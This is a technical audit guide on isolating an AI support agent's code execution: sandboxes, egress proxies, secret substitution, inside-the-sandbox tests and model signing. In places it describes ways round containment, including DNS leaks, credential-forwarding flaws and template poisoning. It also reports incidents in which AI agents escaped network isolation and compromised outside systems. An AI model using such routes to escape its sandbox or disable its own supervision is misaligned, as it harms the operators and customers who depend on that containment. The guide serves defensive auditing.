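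Start-up time is a weak reason for the shop to choose an ordinary container. It receives 20,000 texts a day, or one every 4.3 seconds on average. If each needs a new Kata sandbox that takes 1.9 seconds to start, an average of fewer than one will be starting at any moment. Customers would get replies about 1.3 seconds later than with Docker, too short a delay to notice in an email. The model takes most of the time anyway. *Airlock* (2026) found that model calls accounted for over 70% of the time from request to response in tests of the agent OpenClaw.

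*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. It proposes confining the script with restrictions that an ordinary Linux user can apply, and aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds. The argument is stronger for an agent that opens a new sandbox for each of several hundred calls than for the support agent, which needs one sandbox per conversation. *Sandlock* also still runs the script on the host's kernel.

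A missing container image adds more delay than a virtual machine does. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image was not yet on the machine. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 to download and unpack one layer, which held large data-science packages that a refund calculation doesn't need. A sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds with one such package already loaded.

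Operators can also keep a pool of sandboxes running in advance. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) claims that this cuts the wait to less than a second. With either method, the auditor should confirm that the snapshot or waiting sandbox has never held customer data. A snapshot taken after the day's first customer email would copy that customer's details into every later sandbox.

Hardware may determine the choice between Kata, Firecracker and gVisor. Kata and Firecracker usually rely on the processor's virtualisation features, which a rented cloud server may not pass on because it is normally a virtual machine itself. Moore and Zenla put the price of renting a whole physical machine from Amazon at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual one. gVisor runs on both physical and virtual machines.

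### Whether a virtual machine is enough

Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends a separate kernel, preferably through full virtualisation rather than gVisor, but does not make this mandatory.

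Moore and Zenla argue that the usual virtual machines are not enough. In their tests, Kata and Firecracker ran on KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, so the shop still has to trust the host's whole Linux kernel. They cite research in which attackers got Kata and Firecracker to forward harmful operations to that kernel. Their own product uses Xen, a much smaller hypervisor. They conclude that it would have stopped all seven container escapes they examined, but they did not assess Kata or Firecracker against the same seven. Much of that protection comes from giving each container its own kernel, which Kata and Firecracker also do, so the comparison is good evidence for a separate kernel but weaker evidence for Xen.

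*Airlock* raises the separate problem of where the controls run. Its baseline is OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, with the agent and its supervising components in one virtual machine. An agent that took over this machine could switch off its own supervision. *Airlock* divides the components between two virtual machines. On any system, the auditor can check where the program that enforces each rule runs and whether the agent's code could reach it.

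A virtual machine also doesn't restrict access that somebody deliberately gives the agent. If the shop mounts a folder of customer invoices into the microVM, a script can read and delete them just as it could in a container. Open network access is a similar gap, and the next section covers the rules for traffic leaving the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) mentions OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face. These agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get past network controls and reach the internet.

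A separate kernel seems the right minimum for the support agent, because strangers' emails influence the code it runs. An ordinary container next to the order database is not defensible. The choice between gVisor and Kata is less clear. If the shop's servers cannot run Kata, gVisor is defensible on a machine that holds no customer data.

### The cost to developers

Developers often work on an agent on their own computers, where a sandbox gets in the way more than on a server. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network ports, eight disliked setting up their tools again, and seven found sharing files hard or slow.

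The survey covered every kind of sandbox. Prasakis treats the results as informal evidence because the respondents came from his own networks. Among those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered one and 25.7% thought the security benefit was not worth the effort, which suggests that inconvenience is not the main obstacle to using one.

Prasakis then tried five microVM sandboxes for Mac computers on 23 tasks that developers commonly need. His own SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes supported 19 each, and the other three supported 12. Those three make developers choose network ports before the sandbox starts, which is awkward when they don't yet know which ports the program will use. Prasakis built one of the products and chose the tasks, so the ranking deserves some caution, but others can easily check the difficulties he describes.

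SideKernel's convenience features can weaken its isolation. It automatically mounts the current folder, where the agent can edit or destroy anything. It also makes any port the agent opens available on the developer's computer. Prasakis lists both as accepted risks. SideKernel can also save installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, so a malicious package could return in the next session. The auditor should ask the shop's developers which folders they mount and what they save, since they may have added exceptions that are not in the official configuration.

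### Reading the sandbox's settings

As with tokens, the auditor reads the settings from the live system, in this case from a running sandbox that the harness started.

| Setting | What passes | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| User | The script runs under an account other than root | An escaped process may arrive on the host as root |
| Privileged mode | Off | The container loses most of its restrictions |
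| Runtime's control socket | Absent from the sandbox | A script can order new containers with any settings |
| Host mounts | None | A script can read or change the host's files |
| System files | Read-only | A script can replace programs that later scripts use |
| Capabilities | All dropped, with no way to regain privileges | A script keeps some of root's powers |
| Resource limits | Set for processor, memory, disk and number of processes | One script can stop other customers' sandboxes |
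| Lifetime | A new sandbox for each session | A script can read what an earlier customer left |

Programs control Docker or a similar runtime through its control socket. Developers sometimes mount this socket inside an agent's sandbox so that the agent can start containers. A script in the sandbox can then control the host, even if the sandbox looks well restricted.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example Kubernetes configuration with most of these settings. It limits a sandbox to one processor, 1 GB of memory and 512 MB of temporary storage. It also withholds the access token that Kubernetes otherwise places in each container, and identifies the container image by digest so that nobody can replace the image under the same name. The Kubernetes "restricted" policy rejects privileged containers and host mounts for a whole group of workloads, which protects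 the shop if somebody misconfigures one sandbox. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so the configuration is a sensible starting point that still needs testing.

Sources differ on how long an operator may keep a sandbox. NVIDIA accepts a sandbox that exists for a single task or one rebuilt on a schedule, such as weekly. Podala Narasimha's rule is one sandbox per session. A weekly rebuild may suit a coding agent that serves one developer. The support agent reads 140,000 texts a week, and a sandbox kept that long would collect data from thousands of customers, so one sandbox per session fits it better.

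Kubernetes also has a project named Agent Sandbox, but the name doesn't guarantee isolation. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* page describes it as an orchestrator, which creates and manages sandboxes but leaves the isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata. The operator selects the runtime with the RuntimeClass setting. If the operator doesn't set it, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default runtime, which commonly runs ordinary containers.

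The auditor can check whether a sandbox uses gVisor or Kata by comparing the kernel version that a script sees inside it with the version on the host. The versions are the same in an ordinary container and normally differ under gVisor or Kata. Because they can still match under gVisor or Kata, the auditor should also read the running sandbox's RuntimeClass.

Agent Sandbox is still changing. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) announced releases up to version 0.4.3 in May. Podala Narasimha's example uses the v1alpha1 interface, while Kubernetes' *Runtime API* reference gives v1beta1, so a configuration copied from an article may need changes before it works.

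How much of this the shop has to maintain also depends on its cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor, and Microsoft offers managed Kata isolation. Amazon had no managed sandbox runtime in late 2026, so a shop that runs Kubernetes there has to install and patch gVisor or Kata itself.

### Files the agent must not change

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks agents to find their weaknesses, lists two file controls as mandatory in its guidance, along with limits on network traffic. The agent must not write outside its workspace (the folder set aside for its work) or change configuration files anywhere, even inside the workspace.

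Both controls cover files that another program will later run or follow as instructions. For example, a terminal runs certain start-up files whenever someone opens it. If an agent can edit one of these files, it can add a command that runs later, outside the sandbox and with that person's permissions.

The operating system has to enforce these rules, because checks on tool calls do not cover scripts. Its restrictions apply to every process in the sandbox, whichever program started it.

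For coding agents, NVIDIA describes several levels of access. The organisation blocks the most sensitive paths, and no user can approve an exception. Without approval, the agent may read and write files in its workspace, except configuration files, and perform a few other operations that the organisation has listed. Anything else needs a person's approval every time, because an attacker could reuse a permission that a user once gave for a good reason. The support agent has no user available to approve requests, so the sandbox should refuse anything the rules do not allow.

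Configuration files have a stricter rule: only a person may edit them, and only by hand. For the support agent, these files include its standing instructions, its list of MCP servers and the sandbox settings. The notes from earlier conversations are harder to classify, since the agent has to write them. The shop should store these notes apart from the agent's instructions, so that write access to the notes doesn't let the agent change the instructions.

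An agent without a Python tool needs the same controls. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which covers six months of assessments by its red team, notes that a file-editing tool is often enough to let an attacker execute code, because a different program runs the edited file. It advises organisations to restrict writing to a workspace from which nothing can execute, and never to mount a writable folder where another program will later run its contents.

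Linux has a mount option that prevents programs in a folder from running directly, but it doesn't stop Python from running a script stored there. For the support agent, the auditor should therefore look for any process outside the sandbox that executes files from the workspace.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Many agent products put only their command-line tool in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA, hooks, local MCP servers, scripts belonging to skills, and tools for searching and editing files often run outside it. A hook is a command that the harness runs when a particular event occurs, such as a new message arriving. Plug-ins can contain any of these parts, so they need the same check.

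The harness starts a local MCP server by running a shell command stored in a configuration file. If it runs that command under its own account, the server can do everything the harness can. An agent that can edit the file can also choose the command, which is one reason NVIDIA forbids changes to configuration.

To find these processes, the auditor sends test emails that make the agent use every tool. During the test, the auditor records each process on the host, the account it uses and whether it runs in the sandbox. Some parts of the support agent belong outside the sandbox, such as the refund tool, which holds the payment key.

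Suppose the auditor also finds a hook that passes each reply to a shell command for formatting. Replies can include a customer's words, so untrusted text can reach a shell outside the sandbox. This is an audit finding even if the Python sandbox has no flaws. The shop could move the hook into a sandbox or replace the shell command with a function that treats the text only as data.

NVIDIA recommends applying the sandbox's restrictions to all of the agent's operations and, where possible, running each part under its own account. To check this, the auditor adds a harmless hook to a test copy of the agent. The hook records the kernel version and the name of the account it runs under. If it records the host's kernel version while scripts in the sandbox record a different one, the hook is running outside the sandbox.

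### Testing from inside the sandbox

Settings show only what the organization intended, so the auditor tests them with a script that attempts each prohibited operation. The harness should run this script through the agent's own Python tool. An administrator's terminal in the container may use a different account and permissions, so results from it may not apply to the agent's process.

This short script tries to create a file in three places:

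```python
from pathlib import Path

def try_write(folder):
    try:
        Path(folder, "audit-test").write_text("test")
        return "written"
    except OSError as error:
        return error.strerror

print("workspace:", try_write("/workspace"))      # must succeed
print("system:", try_write("/etc"))               # must fail
print("configuration:", try_write("/agent-config"))  # must fail
```

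The write to the workspace is permitted and has to succeed, like the permitted operation in the tool tests. If it fails, the script may be broken or the disk may be full.

The error messages also help explain why an attempt failed. On an ordinary Linux kernel, "Read-only file system" confirms that the system files are read-only. "Permission denied" means that only the account's permissions stopped the write, so a process that became root might succeed. "No such file or directory" may mean that the shop has kept its configuration out of the sandbox, which is good, or that the auditor mistyped the path.

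The auditor tests the remaining settings on a copy of the system, because a missing memory limit could otherwise stop the live service:

- The script looks for a marker file that the auditor placed on the host, and must not find it.
- It tries to open the runtime's control socket, which must not exist.
- It tries to mount a file system, and the kernel must refuse.
- It requests more memory than the limit allows. The kernel must stop it while a second sandbox continues to work.
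- It starts more processes than the limit allows, and the extra ones must fail.
- It leaves a file in the workspace. A script in the next session must not find that file.

The last test should cover several sessions, because a harness that keeps a pool of waiting sandboxes may not reuse the same one straight away. It should also include a session that crashes or times out, since the harness may delete a sandbox only after a session finishes normally.

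A strict sandbox may also refuse operations that the agent needs. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions, many of them data-science tasks, and found that agents imported new packages after the first step in 30.8% of them. If a sandbox has read-only system files and no internet access, those packages must already be in the image. The support agent's calculations need only what comes with Python, but the auditor should also run a set of ordinary customer emails through the restricted sandbox, because somebody will eventually loosen the settings if legitimate refunds fail.

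## Checking network access and secrets at the sandbox boundary

A script that cannot escape its virtual machine can still send data out over the network. Egress control limits where that traffic can go. A related control keeps passwords and keys out of the sandbox, so the script has none to send.

The support agent's Python scripts only do arithmetic, so the safest configuration is to give them no network access. Suppose the shop now lets the scripts query its courier's tracking service to see whether a parcel was damaged on the way. This adds one permitted destination and one secret, the key the courier issued to the shop. Making this query through a fixed-format tool outside the sandbox would be safer, but many agents need some direct access, such as coding agents that install packages.

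### How default-deny egress works

Under default deny, traffic can leave the sandbox only for destinations on an allow-list. A query to the courier goes through six steps:

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. It can connect only to a proxy, a program on the host that forwards permitted traffic. A firewall can enforce this. The design in *Tracekit Box* goes further and gives the virtual machine no network card, only an internal channel to the host.
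2. The script sends the proxy the name and port of the server it wants, here `api.courier.example` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy refuses any combination that is not on the allow-list.
3. The proxy looks up the numeric address that belongs to the name. The sandbox cannot look up names itself.
4. The proxy checks that address. It refuses private addresses, the host's own addresses and the cloud provider's metadata service, even if the name is on the allow-list.
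5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. A second lookup might return a different one.
6. The script opens an encrypted connection through the proxy, which first checks that the server name in the opening message matches the name from step 2.

Step 3 is included because a name lookup is itself outgoing traffic. The Domain Name System (DNS) forwards a query to the domain owner's name server, and the name being looked up can contain data. *Tracekit Box* cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS because the network filter did not cover DNS.

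The microVM product Docker Sandboxes had the same kind of gap. It applied its allow-list to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.13.0 up to the fix in 0.33.0. Name lookups therefore need a separate rule and a separate test.

Step 4 protects services that trust anything on the same network. The shop's order database and model server probably have private addresses. A cloud server can use the metadata service, at a fixed address inside the provider's network, to fetch information about itself and often temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. A script that reaches this service may get access that nobody meant to give the agent. The host's public address is easy to miss because many cloud providers translate it, so the host's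 own settings don't show it. In Tracekit Box, the operator has to add it to the blocked addresses by hand.

Traffic other than web requests needs rules too. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese summary of an article by Docker, Docker Sandboxes blocks UDP and ICMP traffic and requires a rule with an address and port for any other non-web connection.

Network rules can fail without any change to the configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes applied its ICMP block when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code once allowed all outgoing traffic under a setting meant to block it. An auditor who read only that setting would have missed the problem.

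### What each layer can read in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. It hides different things from different layers, which limits the rules each layer can enforce.

| Layer | What it can read of an HTTPS request | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall that checks addresses | Numeric address, port, amount and timing of traffic | Page address, headers, content |
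| Name resolver | The name the proxy or script looked up | Everything after the lookup |
| Proxy that does not decrypt | Requested host and port, server name in the opening message | Page address, headers, content |
| Proxy that decrypts | The whole request and response | Only data that the script encrypted separately |

A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can restrict the support agent to the courier's server, but it cannot distinguish a tracking query from an upload of customers' addresses. It also cannot check whether the encrypted request is for the same site named in the connection's opening message, which matters where one provider hosts many sites at a shared address.

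Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension that encrypts the real server name and leaves only the hosting provider's name readable. This makes browsing more private but makes it harder for an allow-list to check where a connection is going. Tracekit Box refuses connections that use the extension, and this breaks some browser-based tools.

To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate for each site, and the sandbox has to accept it. Programs that accept only the site's original certificate stop working. The proxy also handles customers' data unencrypted, so it needs protection too. For the support agent, it seems reasonable to decrypt traffic with the courier, since the shop knows what a tracking query looks like and can block anything else.

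### The reach of an allowed destination

An allow-list restricts which servers the sandbox can send data to, but not where those servers send it next. Suppose the list includes a courier service that lets callers register a web address for delivery updates. A hijacked script could register an outsider's address and put a customer's details in the reference field, and the courier would send them to that address. The proxy would record only a permitted connection to the courier.

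*Tracekit Box* gives the real example of a public service that fetches modules for the Go programming language. The service contacts whatever host a module's name specifies, so an agent with access to it can send data to any domain it chooses. The only remedy *Tracekit Box* offers is a smaller allow-list. Sites where anyone can open an account pose a similar problem, since an attacker may have one too.

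An allowed service can also have vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since added network controls intended to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

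Many sandboxes have access to a package proxy, an internal server that downloads software from public registries on behalf of machines without internet access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes four recommendations for these servers:

- Block the functions that a client never needs in order to download packages, such as administration, configuration and token renewal.
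- Limit the package proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual traffic, including long connections, bulk data moving outward, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to an administrative function.
- Treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet.

The second recommendation is the easiest to test. The auditor tries to connect from the package proxy itself to a server that is not a registry, and the connection should fail. The support agent needs no extra packages, so its sandbox should have no access to a package proxy.

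For each entry on the allow-list, the auditor asks the entry's owner what the destination can store, forward or fetch for a caller, and who else has an account there. This takes time, so it is a good reason to keep the list short. According to @IT's summary, Docker advises that default deny with a long allow-list is closer to default allow than it looks.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Each tracking query must include the courier's key, but the script doesn't need to hold it. A key inside the sandbox can leak through a reply, a log or an image published by mistake. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, strangers used the Amazon cloud keys after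 a median of 51 seconds and had used all of them within 15 minutes.

Those images were public, so the times don't apply to a shop's private image. Still, they make it unwise to rely on noticing a leaked key and replacing it. In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody ran a model with those keys, so narrow permissions help even after a leak.

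Secret substitution keeps the real key on the host. The script puts a placeholder string in the request header where the key belongs. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the shop has approved this key for this destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. If a hostile email makes the script send the placeholder to an outsider, the outsider can't use it.

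The protection depends on how narrowly the shop has approved the key's use. Tracekit Box ties each secret to exact server names and one header, and blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it decrypts. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, custom secrets can use wildcards, so an approval for `*.courier.example` would include the courier's test servers and any others it adds later. Docker's proxy adds no credentials to unencrypted requests, which anyone along the route could read.

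A server may also repeat the key in its response, for instance in an error message. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets in responses, including several encoded forms. Docker warns, however, that the proxy cannot recognise every transformation, such as a key split across two fields. The auditor should also look for the OAuth passthrough setting, which sends real login tokens into the sandbox.

Substitution prevents a script from copying a key, but while the sandbox runs, a hijacked script can still make any request to the courier that the key permits, so the key's scope still matters. If the key could also book shipments, an attacker could book them at the shop's expense.

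Substitution also does not replace egress rules. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, offers substitution with every network policy, including open internet access. A sandbox configured that way would protect the courier's key but still allow the customer's address to be sent anywhere on the internet.

The shop should also check for credentials that the cloud platform supplies. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described flaws in a software helper for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the virtual machine's isolation held, but BeyondTrust could read temporary credentials for the cloud role attached to the sandbox. It recommends attaching no role where the code needs no cloud access, as is the case for the support agent's calculations and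 tracking queries.

### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker Sandboxes could send a real key to the wrong server even though it used substitution. The flaw involved kits, which are packages of agent configuration that can come from third parties. A kit names the services it needs and the domains that should receive each key. When a developer approved a kit, Docker Sandboxes recorded those domains.

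According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and did not recheck the domains that would receive the key. A malicious update to the kit could name a different domain, and the proxy would then send the real key there without a new prompt. The microVM still worked as intended, because the proxy that released the key ran outside it.

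The flaw affected 13 services from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and the disclosed findings do not confirm widespread exploitation, according to the technology magazine PCQuest. The fixed version enforces the approved domains separately for API keys and login tokens, and treats an approval without a domain as missing.

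The log recorded that the proxy had allowed the connection, but not that it had inserted a key, so a theft would have looked like ordinary traffic to an investigator. An audit should therefore require the proxy to log each use of a secret separately, with the secret's name and the destination.

To test for this kind of flaw, the auditor approves a kit with a dummy key on a test copy, changes the kit's destination to a server the auditor controls, and runs the kit again. The server must not receive the key. Pinning the kit's version, as the shop should do for MCP servers, would also have stopped a malicious update from arriving unnoticed.

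### What the tests of Tracekit Box measured

Tracekit Box, an open-source system by Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs, combines these controls with a record that is hard to alter. A separate program called the signer approves or denies each outgoing connection before it opens, and signs an entry for the decision. The proxy also has the signer record each use of a secret by name and host. The agent's file changes leave the virtual machine only as a proposed patch, and the signer must approve each file before the system writes it. The agent cannot reach the signer, and if the signer stops responding, no new connections can open.

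When a job ends, the operator can export its signed records as one file, which anyone can check offline for alterations. The records show which servers the agent contacted, but not whether the data those servers received was harmless.

Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on a real virtual machine in October 2026. Among other things, the checks confirmed that the machine had no network card, that the proxy refused the metadata address, and that the approved server received the real key while the sandbox held only a placeholder. The proxy also blocked the placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header. Each check covers one representative case, and an auditor could adapt most of them to another sandbox.

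Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and found nine defects that have since been fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to another site while the record showed only the approved one. Docker Sandboxes had a similar problem, which suggests that the code that inserts secrets should be tested more than its small size would indicate.

The evaluation did not include a capable agent trying to escape, the most relevant test in light of the July incident. It also did not measure the delay the proxy and signer add to each connection. In every published record, the signer ran under the same user account as the other host software, so another process under that account could have forged entries. The design is a useful model, but scripted checks by its own developer are weak evidence that it would contain a determined agent.

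### Testing the support agent's boundary

To test the support agent, the auditor needs a server on the internet that logs every request and a domain whose name server logs every lookup. The harness runs the tests through the agent's own Python tool, on a copy of the system that uses a test key from the courier.

| Attempt from the sandbox | Expected result | Log entry that must appear |
|---|---|---|
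| Courier's tracking service, placeholder in the approved header | A tracking record comes back | Allowed, with host, port and rule; courier key used for this host, without its value |
| Auditor's test server, through the proxy | Proxy refuses | Blocked, with host and port; no matching rule |
| Auditor's test server, bypassing the proxy | No connection | Firewall entry for the dropped traffic |
| Lookup of a name in the auditor's domain | No answer | Refused lookup in the resolver's log |
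| Shop's package proxy | Proxy refuses | Blocked; no matching rule |
| Order database | Proxy refuses | Blocked; private address |
| Host's own public address | Proxy refuses | Blocked; host address |
| Cloud metadata service | Proxy refuses | Blocked; metadata address |
| Courier's tracking service, placeholder in another header | Proxy refuses, or the courier receives only the placeholder | Blocked, or allowed with no key used |
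| Auditor's test server, temporarily on the allow-list but not approved for the key | Server receives only the placeholder | Allowed; no key used |

The auditor's test server log must be empty until the last test, and the domain's name server must have received no lookups from the sandbox. These logs are the best evidence of a block because they show what left the shop's network, regardless of what the shop's software reported.

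The database, the host and the metadata service are not on the allow-list, so the proxy would block them even without the address check. To test the address check separately, the auditor adds all three to the allow-list on the test copy and repeats the connection attempts. The proxy must still block them, and the log must record the address as the reason.

If the sandbox has no network card, an attempt to bypass the proxy leaves no firewall entry because it generates no traffic. The auditor instead records the sandbox's list of network interfaces, which should contain only the loopback interface.

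A suitable log may already exist. Docker shows one that lists allowed and blocked requests separately, with the sandbox, host, port, matching rule, time of the last request and number of requests. Because it combines repeated requests into one line, the auditor has to note the count before and after each attempt. The log must be kept outside the sandbox so that a script running inside cannot edit it.

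The auditor then restarts the host and repeats the whole table, since a rule may not survive a restart.

### When a broken network looks like a working block

Eight of the ten attempts can appear to pass if the sandbox has no working network. If the proxy crashed before the audit, for example, the script could not reach the test server, the database or the metadata service, and an auditor who records only failures would conclude that the boundary is secure. Once the proxy is restarted, all three might be reachable.

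The permitted query to the courier reveals the problem, because it fails too. The auditor should make this query immediately before and after each forbidden attempt, as in this log from an imaginary test:

```
TIME      RESULT   HOST                       RULE      KEY USED
10:02:11  allowed  api.courier.example:443    courier   courier-test
10:02:14  blocked  test.auditor.example:443   none      none
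10:02:17  allowed  api.courier.example:443    courier   courier-test
```

The network worked three seconds before and after the refusal, and the log includes the refused host's name. Without the log entry for the refusal, the auditor would know only that the connection failed.

That line is necessary because some faults affect a single destination. The test server may be down, so the auditor should first check that it responds from a computer outside the sandbox. A server in the shop's own office has no cloud metadata service, so an attempt to reach one fails whether or not a rule blocks it.

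Many companies also send outgoing traffic through a second, company-wide proxy. Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* distinguishes the network policy, which sets which destinations are permitted, from the upstream proxy, which determines how permitted traffic reaches them. If the company's proxy blocks the test server, the attempt to reach it fails even when the sandbox's policy allows everything. The courier query still succeeds, so the only sign of the missing rule is the word "allowed" beside the test server's name in the sandbox's log.

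Error messages inside the sandbox are less informative for network access than for files. A refusal from the proxy usually produces a clear error code, but a timeout could mean that a firewall is silently dropping traffic, the server is down or the network is slow. Tracekit Box can also cause a timeout, because by default it holds an unlisted connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to approve it. In its demonstration, the program gave up after five seconds. From inside the sandbox, this looked like an unresponsive server, but the host's record showed that the connection was waiting for approval. Nobody is available to approve the support agent's connections, so its proxy should refuse unlisted destinations immediately, which also makes the test results easier to interpret.

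## Checking where model weights came from

The sandbox and its network rules limit any model, including one swapped in for the approved model. To check whether the shop runs the right model, the auditor has to answer three questions, each with separate evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged? | Its digest matches the one recorded at approval | Whether the file was genuine when the shop approved it |
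| Who published it? | A valid signature from the expected publisher | How the publisher made the model |
| How did they make it? | A signed build or training record | Whether the record is true, and how the model behaves |

The digest has to come from a trustworthy source. If the shop copies it from the page where it downloaded the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the digest.

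The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that develops security practices for AI. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats each piece of signed evidence as a claim, for example that a file has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it, or that the model reached a certain test score. A signature ties the claim to whoever made it. A publisher can sign a false claim, so the shop has to decide whose claims it accepts before it checks any of them.

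### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

At an industry meeting in September 2024, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model really comes from its claimed publisher. OpenSSF has since released a common format for doing so, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature covers all of a model's files:

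1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The shop states which identity it expects to have signed, and which issuer should vouch for that identity. The issuer is usually a login service.
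5. The shop's software checks the signature on the manifest and compares the signer and issuer with the expected ones.
6. It recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares each with the manifest.

Suppose the shop's model has three files, and somebody has altered one of them on the way. The digests here are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest of the shop's copy | Result |
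|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` (the weights) | `4e91…a07c` | `4e91…a07c` | Match |
| `config.json` (settings) | `b2d8…19f3` | `b2d8…19f3` | Match |
| `chat_template.jinja` (template) | `70c5…e8b1` | `d36a…025f` | No match |

Verification fails for the whole model even though the weights are intact. It should fail, because the template arranges the shop's instructions and the customer's email into the text the model reads, and whoever changes it could add an instruction to every conversation. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that a signature on the weights alone does not cover. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents this attack, but open model hubs rarely do so.

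The attacker could also write the new template's digest into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. The attacker would have to sign the new manifest with their own identity. Every digest would then match and the signature would be mathematically valid, but the signer's name would be wrong. If the shop's software accepts any valid signature, it would accept the altered model.

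The verification command therefore has to name the expected signer:

```
model_signing verify sigstore models/support-agent \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity releases@publisher.example \
  --identity_provider https://login.publisher.example
```

The command also specifies the issuer because a different login service might let a stranger claim the same address. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against the organisation's policy before checking the files.

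IBM's *Signature verification* explains, for example, how users can check a Granite model by confirming that the signer was `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and that nobody has added, removed or changed files in their copy. IBM's command skips two paths that belong to the version-control system Git. The auditor should check the shop's own command for such exceptions, because the signature doesn't protect files on a skipped path.

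The shop should take the expected identity from the publisher's website and record it at approval. The model's download page is a poor source because an impostor would put their own identity in the instructions there.

### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

A signer uses a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OMS supports several ways for the shop to learn whose key it is.

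In the simplest signing method, the publisher keeps one key pair for years and hands out the public key. This needs no outside service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the verifier checks the manifest against a known public key. If the private key leaks, however, an attacker can use it to sign malicious models until everyone stops trusting the key.

A certificate is an authority's confirmation that a key belongs to a named organisation. NVIDIA uses certificates for NGC, its model catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's public certificate and verify the model against it. The certificate and the model both come from NGC, so the shop should save the certificate when it first approves a model and investigate if a later certificate differs.

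NVIDIA's signature on a model in NGC, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released. To accept them as Meta's, an organization using the model has to trust NVIDIA's handling or find a signature from Meta.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived signing keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher's training system proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, and the publisher ships proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

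The log also makes secret signing harder. A dishonest employee could still sign a bad model in the company's name, but this would leave an entry that the company can find. The log only helps if somebody at the company watches it, so the auditor should ask who does. If the shop signs its own models, the auditor should also ask who at the shop watches the log.

### Impersonated and re-registered publishers

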